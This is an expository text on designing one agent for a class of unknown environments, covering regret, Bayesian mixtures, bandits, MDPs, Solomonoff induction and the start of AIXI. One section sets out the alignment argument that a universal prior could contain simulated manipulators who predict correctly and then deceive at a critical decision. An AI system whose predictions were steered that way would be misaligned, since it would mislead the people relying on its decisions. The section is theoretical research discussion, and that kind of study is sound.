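# Designing One Agent for Many Environments, Including Unknown Ones

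## The problem of acting in a world nobody can fully describe

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information from its surroundings, called its environment, and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Designers can describe some environments completely. The rules of chess, for example, fix every legal move and every result, so a program can search the positions that can follow. Aslanides points out in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates general-purpose learning agents, that chess and Go would both be trivial with unlimited computing power. A program could enumerate the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves, assume that each player picks the best move, and read off the best first move. Chess is hard only because this tree is so large.

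A household robot faces another kind of difficulty, because no rulebook lists what will happen when it pushes a particular door or lifts a particular glass. A software agent on the internet has no rulebook either, since pages change and people and other programs respond to what it does. More computing power does not supply the missing rules, so the agent has to learn them by acting, and some actions could do lasting damage. Planning means choosing actions in a known environment, while reinforcement learning means learning to act in an unknown one by trial and error. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls reinforcement learning the fundamentally harder problem, because the agent must learn the environment before it can plan in it.

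One response is to choose a broad class of possible environments and look for one policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well across the whole class. The agent then learns from experience which of these environments it is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes the most ambitious version, an agent that starts with every possible environment and discards those that don't fit what it observes, much as an idealized scientist would. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter made this precise with AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and that no actual computer can run. The idea is still in use. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), places "Universal AI" at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence, beyond human-level systems and superintelligence.

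### Histories and policies

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The observation and reward together form the percept $e_t$. Leike suggests that for a robot, the actions are motor movements and data sent over a network, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$.

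A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action, and this probability may depend on the entire past. The true environment $\mu$ is the one the agent is in. There are finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, and with the discounting described below, every environment has at least one best policy.

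All the definitions use one small example. A robot delivers one parcel a day to the top floor of a building. If it takes the stairs, it always arrives late and earns 0.5. If it takes the elevator, it earns 1 when the elevator works and 0 when it does not. The designer knows the robot will operate in one of two buildings. The elevator has an 80% chance of working each day in the reliable building and a 20% chance in the faulty one. Each day is independent of the others. Nobody tells the robot which building it is in.

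A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions and percepts. If the robot rides the elevator on the first two days, the history "it worked both times" has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the reliable building and 0.04 in the faulty one. All learning in this setting comes from such differences. The stairs give the same reward in both buildings, so a robot that takes them learns nothing about which building it is in.

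### Value, discounting and regret

Over an endless run the sum of rewards can be infinite. The agent therefore weights the reward at step $t$ by a discount function $\gamma_t$ with a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ on. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after a history is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right].$$

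The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected amount. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so one can read it as a weighted average reward per step. Always taking the stairs has value 0.5 in both buildings. Always riding has value 0.8 in the reliable building and 0.2 in the faulty one. The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the highest value any policy reaches, which is 0.8 in the reliable building and 0.5 in the faulty one.

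How far ahead such an agent looks depends on how it discounts future rewards. The usual discount is geometric, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for some constant $\gamma$ below 1. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the horizon is 29 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 299 when $\gamma = 0.99$, and it stays the same as the agent ages. If the weight at step $t$ is instead $1/t^2$, the horizon is about 19 times the agent's age, so at step 100 the agent looks about 1,900 steps ahead. A growing horizon makes exploration more attractive, because the agent has longer to benefit from what it discovers.

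Value looks forward from a given history. Regret counts what the agent has lost since the start. It is the difference between the total reward that the best policy for the true environment would have collected over the first $m$ steps and the total that the agent's own policy collects, both in expectation:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right].$$

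There is no discount in this formula. Regret that grows more slowly than $m$ ("sublinear" regret) means that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. Here is the regret of three policies for the delivery robot over 100 days:

| Policy | Reliable building | Faulty building |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the stairs | 30 | 0 |
| Always take the elevator | 0 | 30 |
| Ride for 10 days; keep riding if the elevator worked at least 6 times, otherwise take the stairs | about 0.9 | about 3.2 |

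Each fixed choice is perfect in one building but loses 30 in the other. The learning policy is perfect in neither, but its worst loss is about a tenth as large. This is the argument for designing one learning policy for a class of environments, and it depends on ten bad days doing little harm.

### Averaging over the class

The ten-day trial is an ad hoc rule. The Bayesian approach derives the rule from an explicit statement of uncertainty. The designer gives each environment $\nu$ in the class $\mathcal{M}$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$ above zero, and the agent predicts with the weighted average of all of them, the mixture $\xi$:

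$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it.

Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0.5 on each building. The mixture gives the elevator a 50% chance of working on the first day. If it works, the weight of the reliable building rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the predicted chance for the next ride becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it fails, the weight falls to 0.2 and the prediction to 0.32. Every working ride multiplies the odds in favor of the reliable building by four, and every failure divides them by four. No single failure rules out a building, because both are stochastic, whereas in a class of deterministic environments one wrong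 prediction eliminates a hypothesis permanently.

On the first day the stairs and the elevator have the same expected reward, 0.5, but the elevator is the better choice for a robot that has only two days to work. Taking the stairs both days earns 1.00. If the robot rides the elevator on the first day, it expects 0.5 from that ride. With probability one half the elevator works and the robot rides again, for an expected 0.68; otherwise it switches to the stairs for 0.5. The total is 0.5 + 0.34 + 0.25 = 1.09. The extra 0.09 is the value of the information from the first ride. It comes from planning with a mixture that changes as the data come in, so the robot needs no separate bonus for curiosity.

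A policy that maximizes value in the mixture is Bayes-optimal. For the delivery robot with $\gamma = 0.9$, this policy is to ride until failures outnumber successes by two, and take the stairs from then on. Its value in the mixture is about 0.60. A robot that knew its building from the start would average (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65, so not knowing the building lowers the value by about 0.05. Leike proves that in general no policy can have a higher value in the mixture than this average of the separate optimal values.

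### From bandits to all computable environments

The two buildings belong to the simplest class in the field, the multi-armed bandits, which are named after slot machines. In a bandit, the reward depends only on the current action, not on earlier ones. Because of this, even crude rules, such as trying a random action with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, eventually come close to the best possible performance, and research has moved on to the constants in the guarantees. The Bayes-optimal policy can also be computed. Gittins showed in 1979 that it is enough to calculate a single number for each arm, independently of the others, and play the arm with the highest number.

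Now suppose that the elevator, once stuck, stays stuck until the robot calls for a repair, and that a lamp beside the door shows whether it is running. Today's action then changes tomorrow's options, and the building is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent can see everything it needs for a good decision, so once it knows the MDP it needs no memory. The assumption also allows precise guarantees. Leike reports a bound by Auer and colleagues for MDPs without traps, which are situations the agent can never recover from. Up to logarithmic factors, regret after $t$ steps is at most on the order of $dS\sqrt{At}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and $d$ is the number of steps it takes on average to get from one state to any other, so four times as many steps only double the bound.

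The factor $S$ is a problem because algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting every state several times. The Atari 2600, a game console on which researchers have tested many learning agents, has 128 bytes of memory and so up to $256^{128}$ states, though a game can reach only a tiny fraction of them. An environment that contains another learning agent is also generally not an MDP in terms of what is visible, because what that agent does next depends on its past and not just on the last thing it saw.

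Without the lamp, the robot has to infer from its earlier rides whether the elevator is stuck. The environment still has a state that follows the MDP rule, but the agent sees only indirect signs of it. This is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Most everyday tasks are like this. Leike's example is the supermarket, where the shelves don't show which items are missing at home. If the number of hidden states is finite, the agent can summarize its history as a list of probabilities, one for each state. Planning is still far harder than in an MDP, even for an agent that knows the POMDP exactly. An algorithm can find the best policy for an MDP in polynomial time, but planning in POMDPs is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. If infinitely many hidden states are allowed, any environment is a POMDP, because the whole history can serve as the state.

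The broadest class in regular use contains all computable environments, those whose probabilities some program can calculate. Because programs can be listed, a designer can spread a total weight of 1 over all of them without giving any of them zero. A universal prior does this, usually with more weight for simpler programs. Leike considers computability a weak assumption, on the grounds that current physical theories are computable and that a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. The assumption does not guarantee a fixed set of states that an agent can revisit, or any resemblance between past and future beyond the fact that the same program generates both.

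A further assumption, that the agent can recover from its mistakes, can hold or fail in any class above the bandits. An MDP is ergodic if every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, and weakly communicating if for any two states at least one policy does. Atari games satisfy something like this because a lost game restarts, but a robot that has driven off a cliff can't recover. The regret bound for MDPs needs such an assumption, and it is the most plainly false one for a household robot.

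### Three choices for the designer

Leike states the general problem as choosing a policy that maximizes expected reward in any environment of a given class. The delivery robot example shows that this is impossible if taken literally, since the best policy for one building is to ride on the first day and the best policy for the other is not to. Leike leaves the statement vague on purpose, so the designer has to make it precise by deciding which environments belong to the class, how much weight each gets, and what counts as performing well.

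A class that is too small leads the agent to make confident mistakes. In a third building, for example, the elevator works every weekday but never on weekends. The robot with its two hypotheses sees five successes and two failures a week, which multiplies the odds for the reliable building by 64, so it is soon almost certain that it is in that building. It then rides on weekends too and earns nothing on those days. More data can't correct this, because neither hypothesis distinguishes weekends from weekdays. Statisticians call a learning problem realizable when the true environment is in the class. Most of the guarantees in this field hold only for realizable problems, which is a strong reason to make the class as large as possible. But a larger class requires more computation and weakens the results that anyone can prove.

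The weights matter even when the class is right. If the designer gives the reliable building a prior weight below about 16%, the Bayes-optimal robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ never tries the elevator. Taking the stairs gives it no evidence about which building it is in, so its weights never change. In the reliable building, it loses 0.3 in reward every day as a result. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold drops to about 2%, because a more patient robot has more to gain from learning whether the elevator is reliable. A larger data set would not help, since the prior determines which data the robot collects.

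Different criteria for good performance lead to different policies even in this toy problem. The Bayes-optimal policy has the best average value over the two buildings, given the weights. But with equal weights and $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot in the reliable building has a 1 in 16 chance of seeing two more failures than successes at some point, and it then gives up a good elevator forever. Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to approach the best possible value in every environment of the class, which rules out this policy and means the robot must keep testing the elevator now and then. Minimizing the loss in the worst building leads to yet another policy. Leike compares many such criteria and still lists the right one for general reinforcement learning as an open question.

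### Is there a general method to find?

The proposal rests on the hope that competence across many environments comes from something compact enough to find and analyze. If a capable agent can only be a collection of special solutions, a theory of one policy for a broad class of environments will describe nothing that anyone could build. Disagreement over this is especially lively around the learning-theoretic agenda, a research program on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) surveys the state of the program, which starts from the conjecture that intelligence, the ability to promote one's goals in an environment one does not fully know, is a natural concept with a useful mathematical theory.

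The main empirical argument for a simple core is that evolution shaped human brains on prehistoric problems, such as finding food and getting along in a group, yet the same brains later took people to the moon. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated algorithms, each tailored to one kind of problem, trial and error on the prehistoric problems should have produced something that solved those problems and almost nothing else. It would be about as unlikely to cover rocket engineering as a random program. The moon landing is unsurprising if one simple algorithm can solve a very wide range of problems, because a blind search has a fair chance of finding a simple algorithm, and this one would work far beyond the problems that guided the search.

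The brain looks like the heap of makeshift solutions that the moon argument rules out, but it might still owe its breadth to a simple core. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* summarizes a 2008 book in which Marcus, a psychologist, argued that the mind is a "kluge," clumsy yet surprisingly effective, because evolution only adds small changes to what is already there. The backward-installed retina is an example from the body. A simple core could exist in such a brain, badly implemented and buried under old code. Marcus's evidence doesn't exclude this, because it concerns the flaws of human thinking rather than its reach, which is the subject of the moon argument.

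A better objection is that intelligence may consist of many innovations, each of which helps somewhat over a fairly broad range of tasks, rather than one algorithm or a set of unrelated ones. The analogy is to the human body, which handles an enormous variety of physical tasks using many features that are each useful for many things, with no single principle that explains how. Defenders of the simple core answer that the body does have one: a spine, jointed arms and legs, and hands with fingers. They argue that these suffice for nearly everything people do with their bodies, and that the remaining detail makes people better at it. Similarly, they argue, only a few of the innovations behind intelligence may matter if one ignores differences of degree, such as a polynomial factor in running time or a logarithmic factor in regret.

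That answer is a large concession. Whether a dozen broad innovations make a "simple core" or a "collection" is partly a matter of wording, and for anyone building a working agent, a polynomial factor can turn a one-second computation into one that takes a century. The moon argument is strong evidence against a mind made only of narrow tricks but almost none against a mind made of broad ones, since broad tricks can also combine to solve new problems. The landing also took hundreds of thousands of people drawing on centuries of written knowledge, so it is a doubtful measure of what a single brain can do.

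Human success might instead come from a good match between one set of built-in expectations and one world. From a great many brains, evolution selected those whose expectations suited this planet. In terms of the delivery robot, it may have tuned the weights rather than found a method that works in every building. But this does not explain why expectations simple enough for evolution to find keep working for electricity, orbits and computers, which no ancestor had to deal with. Some regularity in the actual world must explain that, and the class of all computable environments has no such regularity built in.

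The two sides are arguing about algorithms, but a theory of agents can be useful without an elegant algorithm. It can establish how much regret is unavoidable over a given class of environments, and how much data and computation any agent needs to get close to that limit. These results apply to any program, whether it is short and simple or assembled from thousands of tricks.

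## Universal induction as a way to predict an unknown environment

An agent needs good predictions before it can make good plans, and prediction is easiest to study when the agent only watches. Suppose the delivery robot's building keeps a log with a 1 for each day the elevator works and a 0 for each day it fails. The robot has to predict the next digit, and nothing it does affects the log. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a single method for predicting any sequence that a computer program could generate. Researchers call it Solomonoff induction, or universal induction.

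### Why a general learner needs a bias

A three-day log of 0s and 1s has eight possible sequences. Two simple rules for predicting it both guess 0 on the first day. After that, "repeat" guesses that each day will match the day before, and "switch" guesses that it will differ. Here is how many correct predictions each rule makes on each sequence.

| Log | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | Average |
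|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Switch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

Every other rule also averages 1.5. Whatever the first two digits are, one of the eight logs has a 0 next and one has a 1, so any guess is right in half the cases. The same holds on every day and for logs of any length. Every predictor therefore does equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible worlds, which is the simplest of the "no free lunch" theorems. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, draws the standard lesson that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

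The uniform average amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides each day's digit. Under that assumption, a robot that has seen the elevator work for 1,000 days in a row should still give it a 50% chance of working tomorrow. Learning from experience requires giving some sequences more weight than others. The usual proposal is to favor simple ones, following Ockham's razor. Leike notes that Solomonoff's theory combines the razor with Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the data. To turn this into a method, Solomonoff needed a measure of simplicity that applies to any sequence.

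### Programs as hypotheses

A Turing machine is an idealized computer that follows a finite table of rules and stores data on tapes of unlimited length. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it, much as one laptop can run many different programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print $x$. A sequence of a million 1s has low complexity, because a short program can print "1" a million times. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the sequence itself is likely to print them.

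Sequences of the second kind far outnumber the rest. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs of under $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of length $n$ has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. This explains the result of the uniform average, which is taken almost entirely over logs with no pattern to find.

The definition also covers hypotheses that involve chance. For a probability distribution $\nu$, such as "the elevator works with probability 0.8 each day," $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

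### Solomonoff's prior

Imagine that fair coin flips fill the input tape of a universal machine. The tape begins with a particular program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Solomonoff's prior probability of a log $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,\in\,D(x)} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) describes the standard machine for universal induction, which reads its input in one direction only. Its tapes hold only 0s and 1s, with no blank symbol to mark the end of a program. The machine can't change a digit once it has printed it. The set $D(x)$ contains the minimal programs for $x$. A program is minimal if it makes the machine print $x$, perhaps followed by more digits, and no shorter beginning of the program does so. Counting only minimal programs avoids counting any tape twice.

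The prior can equally take the form of a mixture, in which each hypothesis has a weight that falls with its complexity:

$$\xi_U(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

The two formulas agree up to a constant factor. A random tape begins with a description of a hypothesis $\nu$ with probability about $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The machine can then use the remaining coin flips to make $\nu$'s random choices, so it prints $x$ with probability $\nu(x)$. Adding up the product of these two probabilities over all hypotheses gives the mixture.

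The class of hypotheses is slightly larger than the class of computable probability distributions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines it as all "lower semicomputable semimeasures." A program can approximate the probabilities of such a hypothesis from below, and these probabilities may add up to less than 1. The missing probability belongs to programs that stop printing at some point, for example because they enter an endless loop. Theorists include these programs because no program can list exactly those that print forever.

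### An update by hand

In the earlier example of the elevator that never runs on weekends, a robot with only two hypotheses became certain of the wrong one. A mixture over programs does better. Take just four programs and suppose that they have the following lengths on some universal machine:

- "Always 1," 4 bits, weight 1/16.
- "Alternate 1 and 0," 6 bits, weight 1/64.
- "Five 1s, then two 0s, and repeat," 10 bits, weight 1/1,024.
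- "Copy the rest of the input tape," a 5-bit instruction, weight 1/32.

The copying instruction works as a hypothesis of pure chance, because coin flips fill the rest of the tape. The two formulas agree on how much it contributes to the probability of any particular seven-day log. In the program formula, the program that copies the log is 5 + 7 = 12 bits long, so it contributes $2^{-12}$. In the mixture, pure chance has a weight of 1/32 and gives the log a probability of 1/128, and their product is also $2^{-12}$.

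The log starts on a Monday, and the robot updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each day. The table gives each weight as a share of the total.

| Time | Always 1 | Alternate | Weekly | Chance | Predicted chance of a 1 the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 56.6% | 14.2% | 0.9% | 28.3% | 85.8% |
| After Monday (1) | 66.0% | 16.5% | 1.0% | 16.5% | 75.3% |
| After Tuesday (1) | 87.7% | 0 | 1.4% | 11.0% | 94.5% |
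| After Friday (1) | 97.0% | 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 97.7% |
| After Saturday (0) | 0 | 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| After Sunday (0) | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| After the second Friday (1) | 0 | 0 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The robot predicts every day correctly except the first Saturday, which it gets badly wrong. The weekly program starts with less than 1% of the weight because it is long. That is enough because each day it predicts correctly doubles its odds against pure chance, and the first Saturday rules out the alternative with the most weight.

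### How many mistakes the predictor can make

The guarantees for universal induction all follow from one inequality. A mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_\nu\,\nu(x).$$

Theorists say that the mixture "dominates" each of its hypotheses. To see what this means for prediction, measure the loss on each day as $-\log_2$ of the probability that the predictor gave to the digit that came up. A digit predicted with certainty costs 0 bits, one predicted at 50% costs 1 bit, and one predicted at 25% costs 2. The probabilities of successive digits multiply to give the probability of the whole log, so the daily losses add up to $-\log_2 \xi(x)$. Taking logarithms in the inequality then gives

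$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \nu(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{w_\nu}.$$

With weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$, the last term is $K(\nu)$, so the universal predictor loses at most $K(\nu)$ bits more than hypothesis $\nu$ on any log of any length. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a single program can still do better on a single sequence. A program that always predicts 0 loses nothing on a sequence of 0s, while the universal predictor always loses something because it also gives weight to other possibilities. In the elevator example, the weekly program starts with a share of 1/113, so the robot can never lose more than $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits. It loses 5.5 bits on the first Saturday alone.

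Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows in a few lines that the number of wrong guesses is limited when the true sequence is deterministic. If the predictor guesses the more probable digit and is wrong, it gave the actual digit a probability of at most one half, so the mistake adds at least 1 bit to its loss. The true program $\mu$ has zero loss, so the predictor's total loss is at most $K(\mu)$ bits. It therefore makes at most $K(\mu)$ mistakes, however long the sequence is. A pattern with a 10-bit program, for example, can cause at most ten wrong guesses. This limit can't be improved for mixtures in general. If a class contains 1,024 sequences with equal weights, one for every way of filling in the first ten digits, even the best predictor can be wrong ten times.

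This bound is impressive for simple patterns but weaker for a household robot. The shortest program that generates a camera's data might run to a megabyte, which would allow up to eight million mistakes. The bound also doesn't specify when the mistakes occur. If the elevator works for 10,000 days and then breaks down permanently, a fairly short program describes the whole log, but the predictor will almost certainly be wrong on day 10,001.

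When the true environment is stochastic, even a predictor that knows it exactly makes mistakes, so the guarantee concerns probabilities. At each step, the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities is at most their relative entropy, which is the expected extra loss measured in natural logarithms. Dominance limits the sum of these extra losses, and the result is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{x_t}\big(\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

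Because the infinite sum stays below a fixed number, its terms must shrink toward zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities, except on a set of sequences with total probability zero. If the true distribution has a 100-bit program, the sum is at most 69.3. The expected number of days on which the robot's predicted probability for the elevator is wrong by more than 0.1 is then at most about 3,500, however long it watches. Leike gives a stronger version in which the predictions converge for the entire future as well as for the next digit.

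Hutter also shows that if a predictor that knows $\mu$ expects to make $E_\mu$ mistakes, the universal predictor expects to make at most $D + \sqrt{4E_\mu D + D^2}$ more, where $D = K(\mu)\ln 2$. If the elevator works 80% of the time and its distribution has a 100-bit program, the informed predictor expects to make about 2,000 mistakes over 10,000 days, and the universal predictor at most about 820 more. Over a million days, the figures are 200,000 and about 7,500, so the bound on extra mistakes falls from 8% of days to under 1%. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states the general condition that prediction works once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the program that generates it.

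These proofs require only that the true hypothesis have positive weight, and don't use the fact that the favored hypotheses are simple. Sterkenburg concludes that dominance explains the predictor's success and that it is unclear what Ockham's razor adds. That is right about convergence, but the weights also determine the size of the bounds. Positive weights on infinitely many programs can add up to 1 only if almost all of them are tiny, so any such prior must eventually give long programs little weight. Hutter argues that $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is the best choice, in the sense that no other weights that a short program can generate give much smaller bounds. Neither argument shows that the actual world is simple, and if it is complicated, the bounds still hold but are too large to be useful.

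### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a sequence that begins with ten 0s. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever, because the second program has to count. But a universal machine can have "ten 0s, then 1s" as a built-in operation, which makes the second program shorter. Suppose the two programs are 5 and 15 bits long on a machine without that operation, and 15 and 5 bits long on a machine with it. After ten 0s, a robot using the first machine favors another 0 by about 1,000 to 1, while a robot using the second favors a 1 by the same odds, although both have seen the same data and follow the same theory.

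The standard answer is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine $U$ can run an interpreter for any other machine $V$, so for every sequence

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{UV},$$

where the constant $c_{UV}$ is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on $x$. It follows that each machine's prior dominates the other's. If the interpreter takes 2,000 bits, one predictor can never fall more than about 2,000 bits behind the other. Both converge to the truth in any computable environment, and Leike observes that this happens even with terrible choices of machine.

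The theorem doesn't help with any particular decision. Sterkenburg explains that for two machines fixed in advance, the difference in complexity per digit disappears as the data grow, but once the data are fixed, someone can always pick two machines whose complexities for those data differ by any amount. A robot always has a finite history when it must act, so some universal machine would always make it expect the opposite. Neth adds that the convergence holds only for the ideal priors, which no program can compute, and that two computable approximations can disagree forever.

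A designer can respond by choosing a machine with a very short rule table and no odd built-in operations. This is sensible, and a camera delivers enough data in a fraction of a second to make up for a 2,000-bit interpreter. But the preference for such machines is itself an assumption about the world, and the theorems don't support it. Rare events are also a problem, because even a robot with years of video may have seen very few fires. A bad machine causes a pure predictor to make a limited number of errors, but it can permanently ruin an agent that also acts.

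### Is the world computable?

Convergence also requires that some program can compute the probabilities with which the observations occur. Hutter and Leike consider this a weak assumption. Sterkenburg finds the assumption hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as anyone knows, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians are.

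The comparison of log losses holds on every sequence, including those that no program generates, so no computable predictor can ever beat the universal one by more than a fixed number of bits. If the universal predictor does badly, so does every computable predictor. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction, which was that induction works if any method does. The comparison is weaker because the universal predictor is itself uncomputable, so nobody could use it. The true distribution may also lie outside the class but close to a member of it. Hutter shows that if the total relative entropy between the two never exceeds a constant, the bounds grow only by that constant.

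### Could simple programs contain manipulators?

The bounds limit how many mistakes the predictor makes, but those mistakes can still fall on the predictions that matter most. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this leaves room for manipulation, because some short programs may contain intelligent beings who deliberately steer the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

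The prior gives shorter programs more weight regardless of how long they run, so a short program that simulates an entire universe can have a high weight. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules and can form complex patterns. Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough for the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for which cell to read as the program's output. If the inhabitants spread through their universe and gain control of that cell, they decide what the program predicts.

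They might have a reason to use this power. If they learn that their universe is simple, they could infer that it carries weight in the universal prior, and that someone in another universe may be using that prior for important decisions. They could simulate the other universe, send correct predictions for a long time, and then send a false one when a decision they care about depends on it. Xu argues that this cheating doesn't have to be written into the program, and so doesn't make it longer, because it follows from the goals of the beings that evolve in the universe the program simulates.

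Their program must still compete with the honest one. The honest program has to contain the physics of the real world and a pointer to one particular camera in it, and that pointer may be very long. The manipulators' program needs no such pointer, because the manipulators do the searching themselves. They consider only places where someone is about to make an important decision with a version of the prior that favors their universe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. If these guesses are right, the two restrictions together would save the manipulators' program 30 to 40 bits, which multiplies its weight by a factor of between a billion and a trillion. The argument also depends on comparing the lengths of two programs that nobody can write down.

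The error bound does not rule this out. If the honest program has $K$ bits, manipulators can cause at most about $K$ wrong guesses, because each false prediction reduces their weight. But one false prediction at the right moment may be enough to achieve their goal.

In *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, an online exchange with Christiano, Michael Cohen, another alignment researcher, argues that the manipulators can't choose what to control because they can't find out which part of their universe the program reads. In Cohen's example, the machine has 80 output instructions with three options each. The $3^{80}$ combinations amount to about 127 bits of uncertainty, which no amount of intelligence can reduce. Christiano replies that the manipulators don't have to guess one combination, because they can write their message in many places at once, such as star-sized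 clumps of matter or the highest-energy events in their universe. A rule that reads such a conspicuous signal is likely to be much simpler than one that reads a particular hard drive on an ordinary planet. This answers the claim that the plan is impossible, but whether it saves enough bits remains open.

A further difficulty, raised in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), is that the manipulators live inside a program and so can't simulate anyone who uses the universal prior itself, which is uncomputable. They can simulate only users of some practical approximation, which would probably penalize slow programs and so give little weight to simulated universes. A commenter answers that manipulation often requires only a rough understanding of the target. For example, an expert on a government panel can guess what makes the government trust an expert without simulating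 the whole government. That is true of people who share a world and can watch each other react, but the manipulators never learn whether their attempts succeeded.

Wyeth (2025) once dismissed the argument but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Solomonoff induction gives no special weight to the possibility that a computer inside the world is doing the predicting, so an agent that uses it would be surprised that its data come from a robot's camera rather than from the inside of a star. A hypothesis in which simulators care about decision-makers would explain this. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, have enormous computing power to spare, and contain beings who care about other universes. The hypothesis also loses weight each time the simulators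 pass up an obvious chance to interfere.

Some researchers doubt that the danger, if real, is limited to Solomonoff's prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the reasoning does not depend on Solomonoff induction. A review published with Xu's essay lists three conditions that would be sufficient for the danger to arise: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations, and enough intelligence to reason about which universes are likely to contain simulators. Any capable learner needs something like the first, and may acquire the third as it becomes more capable. The review therefore looks for a remedy in changing the second, so that the agent's hypotheses would describe a world that contains the agent.

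## AIXI, an agent that plans with the universal prior

Solomonoff's prior predicts a log that the robot observes but cannot influence. To choose between the stairs and the elevator, the robot has to predict what would follow each choice and needs a rule for picking one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) provides both in AIXI, an agent that combines Solomonoff's theory with sequential decision theory, the standard mathematics of planning under uncertainty.

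### From a known environment to an unknown one

Hutter starts with the easiest case, a deterministic environment that the designer knows completely. If the agent runs for a fixed number of steps $m$, a program can calculate the total reward of every possible sequence of actions and choose the best one, much as it could search the whole game tree of chess.

If the environment is known but involves chance, the program should maximize the expected total reward. Later actions should depend on what happens along the way, so the program works backward instead of fixing a list of $m$ actions in advance. For every history that could precede the last step, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. This gives the value of each history, which the program uses to choose the action one step earlier, and so on back to the present. The calculation alternates between a maximum over actions, which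 the agent controls, and an average over percepts, which the environment produces.

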